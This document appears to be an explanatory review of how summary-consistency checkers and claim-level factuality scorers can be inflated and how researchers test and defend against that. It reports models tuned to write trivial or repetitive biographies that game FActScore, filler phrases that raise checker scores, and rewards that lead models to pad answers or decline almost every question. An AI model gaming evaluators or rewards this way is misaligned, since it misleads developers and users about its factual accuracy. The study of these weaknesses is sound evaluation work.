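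QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after the corrections, and Ramprasad and Wallace later say the same of SummaC-Conv. Four of the six evaluators (all but QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini) gave disproportionately high scores to inconsistent summaries with an added source sentence. In many cases, adding the sentence raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

When a checker averages over sentences, the higher score is partly justified. Suppose a summary says only that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, and someone adds a sentence about his laboratory, copied from the source. The source now supports one sentence out of two instead of none. Ramprasad and Wallace accept that the added sentence is consistent with the source, but argue that it shouldn't raise the summary's score above that of the corrected version, because the error is still there. Their argument is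 sound if the score is meant to show whether a summary is free of errors. If the score measures the share of supported content, the increase is correct but easy to misread.

Rewriting summaries with negation had the opposite effect, often lowering their MiniCheck and UniEval scores. For example, one summary said that "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day", and the rewrite said that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought. GPT-4o-mini was somewhat sensitive to negation too, but it consistently scored corrected summaries higher and reacted little to the other rewrites.

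### Finding the filler

For their third experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace wanted phrases that, unlike a sentence copied from the source, contain no facts. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each evaluator and looked for word pairs that were distinctive of that group. The top 100 pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "the document discusses".

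This phrase may be common in faithful summaries, perhaps because careful summarisers often begin that way, but adding it to a bad summary doesn't make the summary more faithful.

They also wrote a second phrase that, unlike the first, claims the summary is consistent with the document, for example "The summary entails the information the document discusses". The wording differs slightly for each evaluator. If the summary contains an error, this claim is false, so a checker that raises its score because of the phrase is rewarding a false statement.

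Replacing the summary with a content-free phrase raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on average. These checkers therefore scored a sentence with no information, or even a fragment of one, higher than a typical summary. When Ramprasad and Wallace instead added a phrase to the end of the summary, scores rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as after a human correction. For most of the trained checkers, this gain was at least as large as the gain from switching from summaries by smaller models such as Llama-7B to summaries by larger ones such as GPT-4 and Gemini. A weak model could therefore match a stronger one on a leaderboard that used one of these checkers by ending every summary with the same phrase.

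They print four examples with the scores of the original sentence, the phrase, and the two combined. The last column shows the simple average of the first two scores.

| Checker | Original sentence | Phrase alone | Both together | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

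The AlignScore example adds the assurance of consistency to a sentence about the PlayStation 4's British release date. The MiniCheck example adds "The document discusses." to a claim that water has "structural memory". Ramprasad and Wallace call such examples cherry-picked, so these two show how large the effect can be but not its typical size.

For UniEval and MiniCheck, averaging accounts for the whole increase. MiniCheck's score for the claim about water may not have changed, and a system that reported each sentence separately would still flag it. The AlignScore and SummaC-Conv examples rose more than averaging can explain. The sentence splitter may have failed to separate the two sentences, so that the checker scored them as one. In that case, the filler would have affected the verdict on the claim itself.

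### Are these fair inputs?

Ramprasad and Wallace raise the objection that no real summary ends with "The document discusses," so there may be no reason to expect sensible scores from checkers built for ordinary summaries. They reply that people present these metrics as measuring consistency between any document and any summary, so it isn't clear which inputs the metrics shouldn't be expected to handle.

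The objection is stronger when the phrase is the whole summary than when it is added to one. Nobody would submit a three-word fragment as a summary, but models do write sentences about the document or about their own summary. Ramprasad and Wallace tried one that could easily appear in real output: "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." They conclude that qualifiers like this can also inflate scores from most of the specialised checkers. Training a model on a checker's scores would also make such phrases more common.

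### GPT-4o-mini and its own knowledge

GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed when the phrases were added. They did change when the corrections were made, which shows that the model responded to some edits.

GPT-4o-mini differs from the trained checkers in at least two ways. It is much more capable, and it scores the summary as a whole, so filler sentences can't raise an average of sentence scores. The experiment can't show which difference matters more. A tester could find out by having GPT-4o-mini score each sentence separately and averaging the results. If adding filler then raised its scores, the averaging would be the cause.

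Its weakness was that it didn't always rely on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each claim has a false variant, and each variant has an altered article that supports it. Applied to penicillin, the design has four conditions:

| Source says | Summary says | Does the source support the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 1928 | Yes |
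| 1928 | 1938 | No |
| 1938 | 1938 | Yes |
| 1938 | 1928 | No |

The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller when the source was false (the last two rows) than when it was true (the first two). It gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with a true source, and in about 3% with a false one. A judge that only compared the summary with the source would separate supported from unsupported summaries equally clearly in both cases.

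The increase is large in relative terms, but such reversals were rare even with a false source. According to the abstract on the paper's NeurIPS page, the judge "likely relies more on parametric knowledge than on the provided source" (parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training). These figures don't support that, because a judge that relied mostly on its own knowledge should usually have preferred the true but unsupported summary. In practice, the smaller gap may cause more trouble than the reversals, since a fixed pass mark could let through more unsupported summaries or reject more supported ones.

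*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to questions with different ones and had newer LLM judges grade answers against them. The judges often failed to follow the new reference, but this problem almost disappeared when the reference matched their own knowledge. They could therefore follow the procedure, but tended to favour their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. The test used short reference answers rather than source documents.

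*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) is closer to summary checking, because its judges scored how faithfully a text reflected its input. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi scored texts based on counterfactual inputs only 0.049 points lower than those based on factual ones. DeepSeek's gap was 0.177, but the researchers considered Kimi more reliable. Neither judge penalised sentences it believed to be counterfactual more than human annotators did.

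### Longer documents and a newer checker

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated most of the harmless rewrites on court judgments, science fiction stories and sets of computer science papers. It used a newer MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the largest original MiniCheck model. The table shows how much each checker's average score changed when GPT-4o inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

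| Checker | Court judgments | Science fiction | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| SummaC, simpler version | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| AlignScore | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| UniEval | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| BARTScore | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

(BARTScore measures how likely a language model would be to write the summary after reading the source.)

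Most of the scores rose, as in the earlier study. The increases on court judgments and science fiction are about what averaging would produce, since those summaries average about 4 and 12 sentences. The computer science summaries average 43 sentences, so one extra sentence could add only about 0.02 to AlignScore's starting value of 0.21, but the score rose by 0.05. Either some summaries were much shorter than average, or GPT-4o changed more than it was supposed to. MiniCheck's score fell on court judgments, which is also odd because a sentence copied from the source should count as supported.

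The largest changes came from negation, which cut MiniCheck's average on court judgments from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. Some of the negated rewrites were not equivalent to the originals, although Mujahid and colleagues treat the drops as a failure to recognise equivalent statements. In their printed example, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite says that they do not, which a checker should mark down. An entailment model flagged 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with 2% to 5% when the edit added a sentence from the source. Mujahid and colleagues take the high rate as a sign that the edit worked as intended, though they acknowledge that nobody checked the rewrites by hand.

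Other recent tests find that trained checkers respond to more than the facts. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-evaluated five metrics on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text, which would help explain why copied sentences score so well. *PlainQAFact* (2025) examined 88 plain-language summaries of medical abstracts. The summaries included true background information missing from the abstracts. Removing the sentences containing this information one by one should have raised the consistency scores, but the scores of the five metrics tested went both up and down.

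None of these studies repeats the test with filler phrases. The larger MiniCheck model might be better at recognising that "The document discusses" has no content, but the share-of-sentences rule in *PrefixNLI* would still give credit for any filler the model accepted.

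## Trivial, repeated and off-topic claims in claim-by-claim scoring

Claim-by-claim scoring has the same weakness as the consistency checkers that average over sentences. Any extra claim that the evidence supports can raise an answer's factual precision, even a trivial one such as "Adil Rami does exist". When researchers trained a model to write biographies made of such statements, the biographies scored 83% on FActScore, compared with 54% for the same model's ordinary biographies.

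### From an answer to a score

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore follow the same basic steps but differ in how they extract claims, where they look for evidence and how they combine the results.

A language model extracts the claims, usually one sentence at a time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that this gives the extractor little context from the rest of the answer, so two sentences that state the same fact produce two claims. SAFE uses FActScore's extraction prompt, then applies its own rewriting and relevance steps. VeriScore uses the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

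FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia as evidence, while SAFE and VeriScore search the web. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision was about 20 points lower for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

Let n be the number of claims extracted, S the number supported, and K the number of supported claims expected from a complete answer. Then

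$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

P is factual precision, R_K approximates recall (the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers), and F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R_K. FActScore reports precision, while SAFE and VeriScore also use K. The user chooses K in SAFE, while VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims extracted from a group of models' answers to the same set of questions.

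The score includes recall (R_K) because precision alone favours very short answers. A biography consisting of one correct claim has a precision of 1. But R_K only counts supported claims, regardless of whether they are the ones a reader needs.

### What padding does to the arithmetic

Suppose a biography of Alexander Fleming contains ten claims, of which the evidence supports six, and K is 10. The table shows what happens when someone adds to the biography without correcting any of the four errors. It assumes that the scorer counts repeated claims separately.

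| Version | Supported / extracted | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ten trivially true claims added | 16 / 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Every claim stated twice | 12 / 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Only the four errors stated twice | 6 / 14 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Adding ten claims such as "Fleming was a person" raises precision from 0.60 to 0.80 and F1@10 from 0.60 to 0.89. The recall term therefore increases the reward for padding. In general, adding m supported claims raises precision by

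$$(1 - P)\,\frac{m}{n + m},$$

so the answers with the most errors have the most to gain.

Stating everything twice leaves precision unchanged but raises recall to 1, since the scorer now counts 12 supported claims, and F1@10 rises to 0.75. A padding test that checked only precision would miss this effect. If the padding repeats only the errors, precision and F1@10 both fall. Verbosity sensitivity can therefore go in either direction here, depending on which claims the padding repeats. A scorer that merged duplicates would give an F1@10 of 0.60 in both cases.

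Padding raises the score more when K is larger. With K = 20, the original biography has an F1 of 0.40, and adding the ten trivial claims doubles it to 0.80.

FActScore can also penalize short answers, to stop a model from scoring well by making only one or two safe claims. This doesn't help against padding, which adds claims and so can only reduce the penalty. Jiang and colleagues make the broader point that having more claims doesn't always mean better coverage, even when none are duplicates.

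### Models tuned to write empty biographies

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to exploit claim-by-claim scoring. For each of five people, they wrote two bad biographies by hand. One consisted of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as that the person has a name. The other restated easy facts in different words, such as that an actress was an Indian citizen, came from India and hailed from India. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write many more from these examples, then fine-tuned both Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the results. The fine-tuned models wrote biographies like these when given FActScore's ordinary biography prompt.

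The table compares Mistral's usual text with text from the two tuned versions. "With CORE" means Jiang and colleagues' method, CORE, first selected the claims to count.

| Subject and scorer | Version | Ordinary text | Trivial text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | Plain | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| | With CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | Plain | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
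| | With CORE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | Plain | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| | With CORE | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% |
| Geography, FActScore | Plain | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| | With CORE | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | Plain | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| | With CORE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

SAFE's relevance check evidently didn't stop trivial claims from earning credit, because trivial biographies scored 84.8%. A claim like "Adil Rami has life" might well pass as relevant to a request for his biography because it is about him.

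The gains were largest for biographies because Mistral's ordinary biographies contained the most errors. In medicine, trivial text gained only 0.2 points.

Even GPT-2 scored 82.2% on FActScore by writing trivial biographies, well above Mistral's score for ordinary text. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition requires some knowledge of the person, because the model needs a true fact to repeat. A trivial claim, such as that the person exists, requires no such knowledge.

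They also tested padding and errors together. They took the claims that FActScore had marked as supported in ordinary responses and had GPT-3.5 make each one false with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the claims into a readable summary, to which they appended sentences from the tuned models. Without CORE, the corrupted summaries needed fewer than ten added sentences to outscore the clean responses. With CORE, their scores stayed fairly stable and never exceeded those of the clean responses.

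Developers should worry most about this case, in which a worse answer outscores a better one because it is padded. However, the plain scorer's failure may be less serious than it looks. The description suggests that the merged summaries left out claims that were unsupported from the start. If so, their precision before padding would have been about 50%. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored only 54%, so if the clean responses were similar, a little padding would have been enough to close the gap.

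### How CORE selects claims

CORE works between extraction and verification. It keeps a set of claims that are informative and don't overlap, and the scorer then checks only those. If x_i is 1 when CORE keeps claim i and 0 when it doesn't, and w_i is the claim's weight, the selection problem is

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{cases}
x_i \in \{0, 1\}, \\
x_i + x_j \leq 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}, \\
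\sum_i p_i x_i \leq 0.
\end{cases}$$

The second condition removes overlap. "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" entails "Fleming discovered penicillin", so CORE can keep only one of them. The third condition guards against an extractor that invents claims. The user sets p, the minimum share of selected claims that must follow from their source sentences. A claim that follows has p_i = p − 1, and one that doesn't has p_i = p, so the sum over the selected claims is zero or less only if the share is at least p.

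The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only the obvious. Jiang and colleagues list some statements, H, that are likely to be true of any subject, such as that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model then estimates how probable the claim c is given each of these statements, and the weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\left[-\log P(c \mid h)\right].$$

A claim with a probability of 0.98 has a weight of about 0.02, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. CORE also subtracts a small amount from every weight, so claims that follow from the list have negative weights and would lower the total if included.

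Suppose an extractor produces three claims from a sentence about Fleming: that he was a person, that he discovered penicillin, and that he discovered it in 1938. Only the date is wrong, so plain scoring gives 2 out of 3. CORE drops the first claim as trivial. It can keep only one of the other two, and it keeps the dated claim because that is more informative, so the score is 0 out of 1.

This example also shows a drawback. When one claim entails another, the more specific one generally has the higher weight but is also more likely to be wrong. An answer that gets the discoverer right and the year wrong receives no credit for the discoverer. This may partly explain why CORE lowered the scores of ordinary text, by about 4 points for biographies under FActScore and 12 points for medicine. Jiang and colleagues had no human judgments of what the scores should have been, so it isn't clear how much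 of the 12-point drop is a correction.

The preference for combined claims is useful when a model hedges by listing alternatives. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer in which a coin lands on both heads and tails. Splitting the answer into two claims would give it a score of 50%, because one of them is true. CORE keeps the combined claim, which is false, and scores the answer 0%. CORE could treat "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 and 1938" the same way.

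CORE's results don't depend much on which entailment model it uses. When it scored ordinary biographies with three different entailment models, the scores had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. The results still depend on those models being accurate, and Jiang and colleagues warn that CORE may not stop every way of inflating a score. Their tuned models had learned to write text that gets inflated scores from the plain scorers, but none had trained against CORE, so the experiments don't show how well CORE would prevent inflated scores if it were used as a training reward.

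CORE's basic weights don't filter out off-topic facts. They would favour keeping a paragraph about immigration law in a lawyer's biography, because it is neither trivial nor repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by 1 or 0, depending on whether the sentence that the claim came from is judged relevant. With this step, CORE relies on a language model to decide what is relevant, as SAFE does.

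### Repetition that the extractor creates

An answer can be concise and still produce redundant claims. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) give the example of a sentence saying that Liam Neeson gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his role in *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg. Their extractor turned it into six claims, including that he gained recognition in the mid-1990s, that he gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his role in the film, and that *Schindler's List* is a film.

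On biographies from 12 language models, CORE cut the average number of claims from 43.5 to 24.0, but the average FActScore fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, so the claims it removed must have been about as accurate, on average, as those it kept. Redundancy in ordinary text seems to have little effect on the average score, but it matters when some answers are much more repetitive than others, or when a model learns to repeat its high-confidence claims.

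Adding context to sentences before extracting claims can create more repetition. If an extractor first expands "he" to "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker" in several sentences, it can then extract the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker from each of them. Rewriting sentences this way raised the average FActScore from 33.0% to 44.6%. With CORE, which removes overlapping and trivial claims, the average rose from 32.3% to 40.9%, so the increase was only about a quarter smaller. Much of the remaining increase may be legitimate, since a checker can hardly verify "He was a director" when the claim doesn't identify "he".

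### VeriScore in 2026

VeriScore gives credit for repeated claims as well as irrelevant ones, as Amatya and colleagues reported in October 2026.

From a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted three song titles as claims and marked them as supported, although a title alone isn't a claim. From another biography, it extracted two versions of the claim that the subject was a community leader, one with "a" and the other with "an", and counted both. When a model had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, it wrote about garden designers in general, and VeriScore gave credit for general claims, such as the claim that garden designers consider the climate.

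These examples come from a larger study that tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual. Amatya and colleagues applied each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the results on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of varied requests for factual information. They then had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant and recalculated the scores without the irrelevant claims.

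| Model | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

For the models that wrote long answers, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact before filtering and tied for the lowest of the long-answer models afterwards, although most differences between these models were not statistically significant.

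FAITH's results show the opposite problem. It had the highest precision but produced an average of only 0.4 supported claims per biography, usually in an answer of a few words. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no claims, and Amatya and colleagues scored those as zero. Leaving them out would have raised its precision from 10% to 78%.

To measure the filter's mistakes, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. Because the filter removed many claims it should have kept, Amatya and colleagues treat the drops in precision as upper limits. If 55% of the removals were correct on each dataset, the true drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact. This estimate is rough because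 the sample, unlike the full set of claims, contained equal numbers of each combination of labels.

The same audit found errors in VeriScore's verdicts. The researchers confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Both researchers had also marked 24 of the 300 claims as not being claims. Wrongly rejecting true claims lowers precision and counting filler raises it, so a plausible overall score could result from two errors that partly cancel.

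When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two runs extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A tester who uses VeriScore for a padding test therefore needs to rerun it on the unedited answers as a baseline, just as with a prompted judge.

The other concerns K, which is a median over a group of models, so adding or removing a model changes every other model's recall. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29, for the same responses. FactGRPO had one significant improvement over the untrained model that wasn't due to very short answers, and it disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23. Chen and colleagues consider K too arbitrary and instead report S, the number of supported claims. This avoids choosing K, but padding raises S directly.

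### Counting important claims for more

Filtering removes claims that don't belong. Another approach gives more weight to claims that answer the question, so adding trivial claims should raise the score less.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a question about how many planets are in the solar system. An answer that says nine but then describes the planets correctly gets high precision, because the wrong number is only one claim among many. The true claims raise the score just as padding would, even if they are relevant.

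To measure this, they had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions and requests. As fact-changing controls, GPT-4o then made two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that made it false. It also labelled the claims in each version as vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether they were true. The table shows the results for questions with a single answer.

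| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Getting the key fact wrong lowered FActScore by only 6 points, but lowered precision on vital claims by 24. The measure in the last row shows the clearest difference, but it also flags 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those answers probably contained errors, but Wanner and colleagues don't separate real errors from false alarms.

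None of the three measures detected missing facts, because leaving out a true claim doesn't make the remaining claims less accurate. Detecting omissions requires a separate list of what the answer should contain. When Wanner and colleagues extracted such lists from source documents, unaltered answers covered 52% of the vital facts on average, and answers missing the key fact covered 27%.

The advantage was smaller for open-ended requests, such as biographies. A wrong key fact lowered FActScore by about 5 points and precision on vital claims by about 7. Which facts are vital is less clear in a biography, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital, compared with about 4 for single-answer questions. The results may be somewhat optimistic because GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and decided which claims were vital. Two different models, or a person and a model, might agree less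 often about what matters.

Wanner and colleagues didn't pad any answers, but we can work out how padding would affect their measures. Trivial additions wouldn't change precision on vital claims as long as the labelling model marked them as less important. Repeating a vital claim could change it. If an answer correctly says that Fleming discovered penicillin but wrongly says that he did so in 1938, and both claims are vital, its vital precision is 1/2. Stating the first claim three more times would raise this to 4/5 unless the scorer merged duplicates. The measure in the last row of the table would still flag the answer, because one unsupported vital claim is enough. However, every extra claim gives the checker another chance to reject something true.

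A scorer could instead give every claim a weight. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but this assumes that each claim is strictly more important than the next. They leave open how to find better weights.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply weights to recall and do away with VeriScore's K. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them and merge near-duplicates to make a list of reference facts. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s). The importance of a fact f is

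$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r - 1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s - 1}{4},$$

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{f\ \text{covered}} \text{imp}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{imp}(f)}.$$

Suppose the list has two facts. The first, that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, gets 5 for both relevance and salience. The second, that he worked at St Mary's Hospital, gets 3 for relevance and 2 for salience. With α and β both at 0.5, the facts have importance 1 and 0.375. An answer that covers only the discovery has an unweighted recall of 0.50 and a weighted recall of 1/1.375, or about 0.73.

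Padding should raise this kind of recall much less than it raises R_K. Each reference fact counts once, however often the answer repeats it, and a trivial or off-topic claim adds nothing unless it matches a reference fact. But precision still counts every claim, so an F1 score that combines the two would still rise when someone adds trivial claims that the evidence supports. Jafari and colleagues didn't test padded answers.

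The method depends heavily on the retrieved documents. In Jafari and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of only 8% on biographies. The same model scored 35% in Amatya and colleagues' test with web evidence and 14% with Wikipedia. Prompts and claim extraction may explain some of the difference, but Jafari and colleagues found that most claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, so many true claims may have been missing from the documents. If the list of reference facts is also incomplete, a good answer will lose recall if it includes facts missing from the list instead of those on it.

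### Factuality scores as training rewards

When Chen and colleagues trained a model with VeriScore, they combined precision with terms for detail and relevance. With the same notation as before, their reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$\text{Reward} = \frac{S}{n + 1} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu B.$$

The first term is close to precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the last two terms.

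They trained several versions with different weights. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so it measures general quality rather than factual correctness. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
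| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. It had 15 more supported claims per answer than the original model, but when Chen and colleagues read its answers, they found that general statements that were true but less relevant had inflated both its precision and its number of supported claims. Adding the preference term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than 2 points compared with training on precision alone.

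Even the first term encourages longer answers. As Amatya and colleagues note, S/(n + 1) rises with the number of claims if precision stays the same. At a precision of 80%, an answer with 5 claims scores 0.67 and one with 20 claims scores 0.76. The detail term also rewards length. With λ at 0.1, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds about 0.07, which is two-thirds of the bonus for winning the comparison. This probably explains why the win rate fell below 50% again in the last row.

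The preference term also relies on a whole-answer judge, which may be biased for or against length. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of overfitting to one judge by using Llama-3.1-8B during training and GPT-4o for the final comparison. They also used different claim-checking models for training and evaluation, but no humans checked the results.

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt this method as FactGRPO and found no measurable benefit from the preference term. Their first run left the term out. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, the resulting model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and its answer still scored 0.67 out of 1 on the precision term. They then retrained with the preference term, and the two models performed almost identically. The judge preferred the trained model's answers about a third of the time, so the term added only about 0.03 to an average reward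 of around 0.3.

This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' result, because Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the original training and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by only 1 to 3 points in their first run, far less than in the original study, so the model had barely begun to learn from the reward. Their results do show that a bonus of at most 0.1 leaves a long, off-topic answer with a high reward. For future work, Amatya and colleagues suggest a reward that counts only relevant, supported claims. This would avoid the problem, but it would need a more accurate relevance filter than the one they tested.

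Other rewards encourage models to write less. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 1 for declining to answer. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining almost every question, although this did not happen in a run that followed the published method.

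The released KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions. On 500 of them, it declined 93%, compared with 10% for the model it was built from, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure excludes declined questions.

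## What a change in score does and does not show

Suppose an evaluator gives "Alexander Fleming, in 1938" a score of 0.3 and a padded version of it 0.6. The increase may be an error caused by the padding. It is also possible that the rewriting model corrected the date, that the prompt asked for thorough answers, or that the short version might score 0.6 on another run. A tester can usually distinguish these explanations with one more comparison.

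### Length and score in ordinary answers

A correlation between length and score in unedited answers is weak evidence of bias. Longer answers may be more or less accurate than shorter ones, and a perfect evaluator's scores would reflect the difference.

Longer answers from the same model can be less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They checked each claim in the answers against a Wikipedia page, then searched Google for any that the page didn't support. Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

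An evaluator would therefore have been right to give the longer biographies lower scores. But some of the decline could come from the scoring, which counts a claim as an error if neither source supports it. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to find. The scorer agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, but this figure doesn't show whether its mistakes were more common in long answers.

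Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three possible causes. One was that early errors lead to later ones. They marked each claim as 0 if supported and 1 if not, and measured how strongly errors correlated with errors a given number of claims later. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero beyond that. They also altered facts in the opening sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. This lowered precision in the opening sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2% after the altered opening and 90.8% after the original.

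Another possible cause was the amount of text already written. The model wrote a section of varying length on the person's early or personal life, then 200 words on their career. Precision in the career section stayed between 92% and 93% however long the first section was.

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues compared biographies that spent 400 words on one topic with biographies that spent 200 words on each of two topics. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model wrote about two topics. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. This makes running out of facts the best supported of the three causes. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers couldn't observe what GPT-4o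 knew, and they tested only that model, which is now old.

Editing the answers avoids this problem, but only if the edit changes nothing else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model that gave lower scores for typing errors. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, so the scores rose and the reward model appeared to penalize initial vowels.

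Their solution is to rewrite twice. For padding, a tester would lengthen an answer y, shorten the result again, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the long one with the original:

$$\text{Effect of length} = R(\text{long}(y)) - R(\text{short}(\text{long}(y))).$$

R is the evaluator's score. Both versions have now been through the rewriting model, so its habit of correcting spelling affects both equally. In the film reviews, the apparent effect of initial vowels almost disappeared. On ordinary data, the estimated effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller with this method than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias came from the simple comparison. These reward models score general quality, so the result doesn't establish how much length affects factual verdicts.

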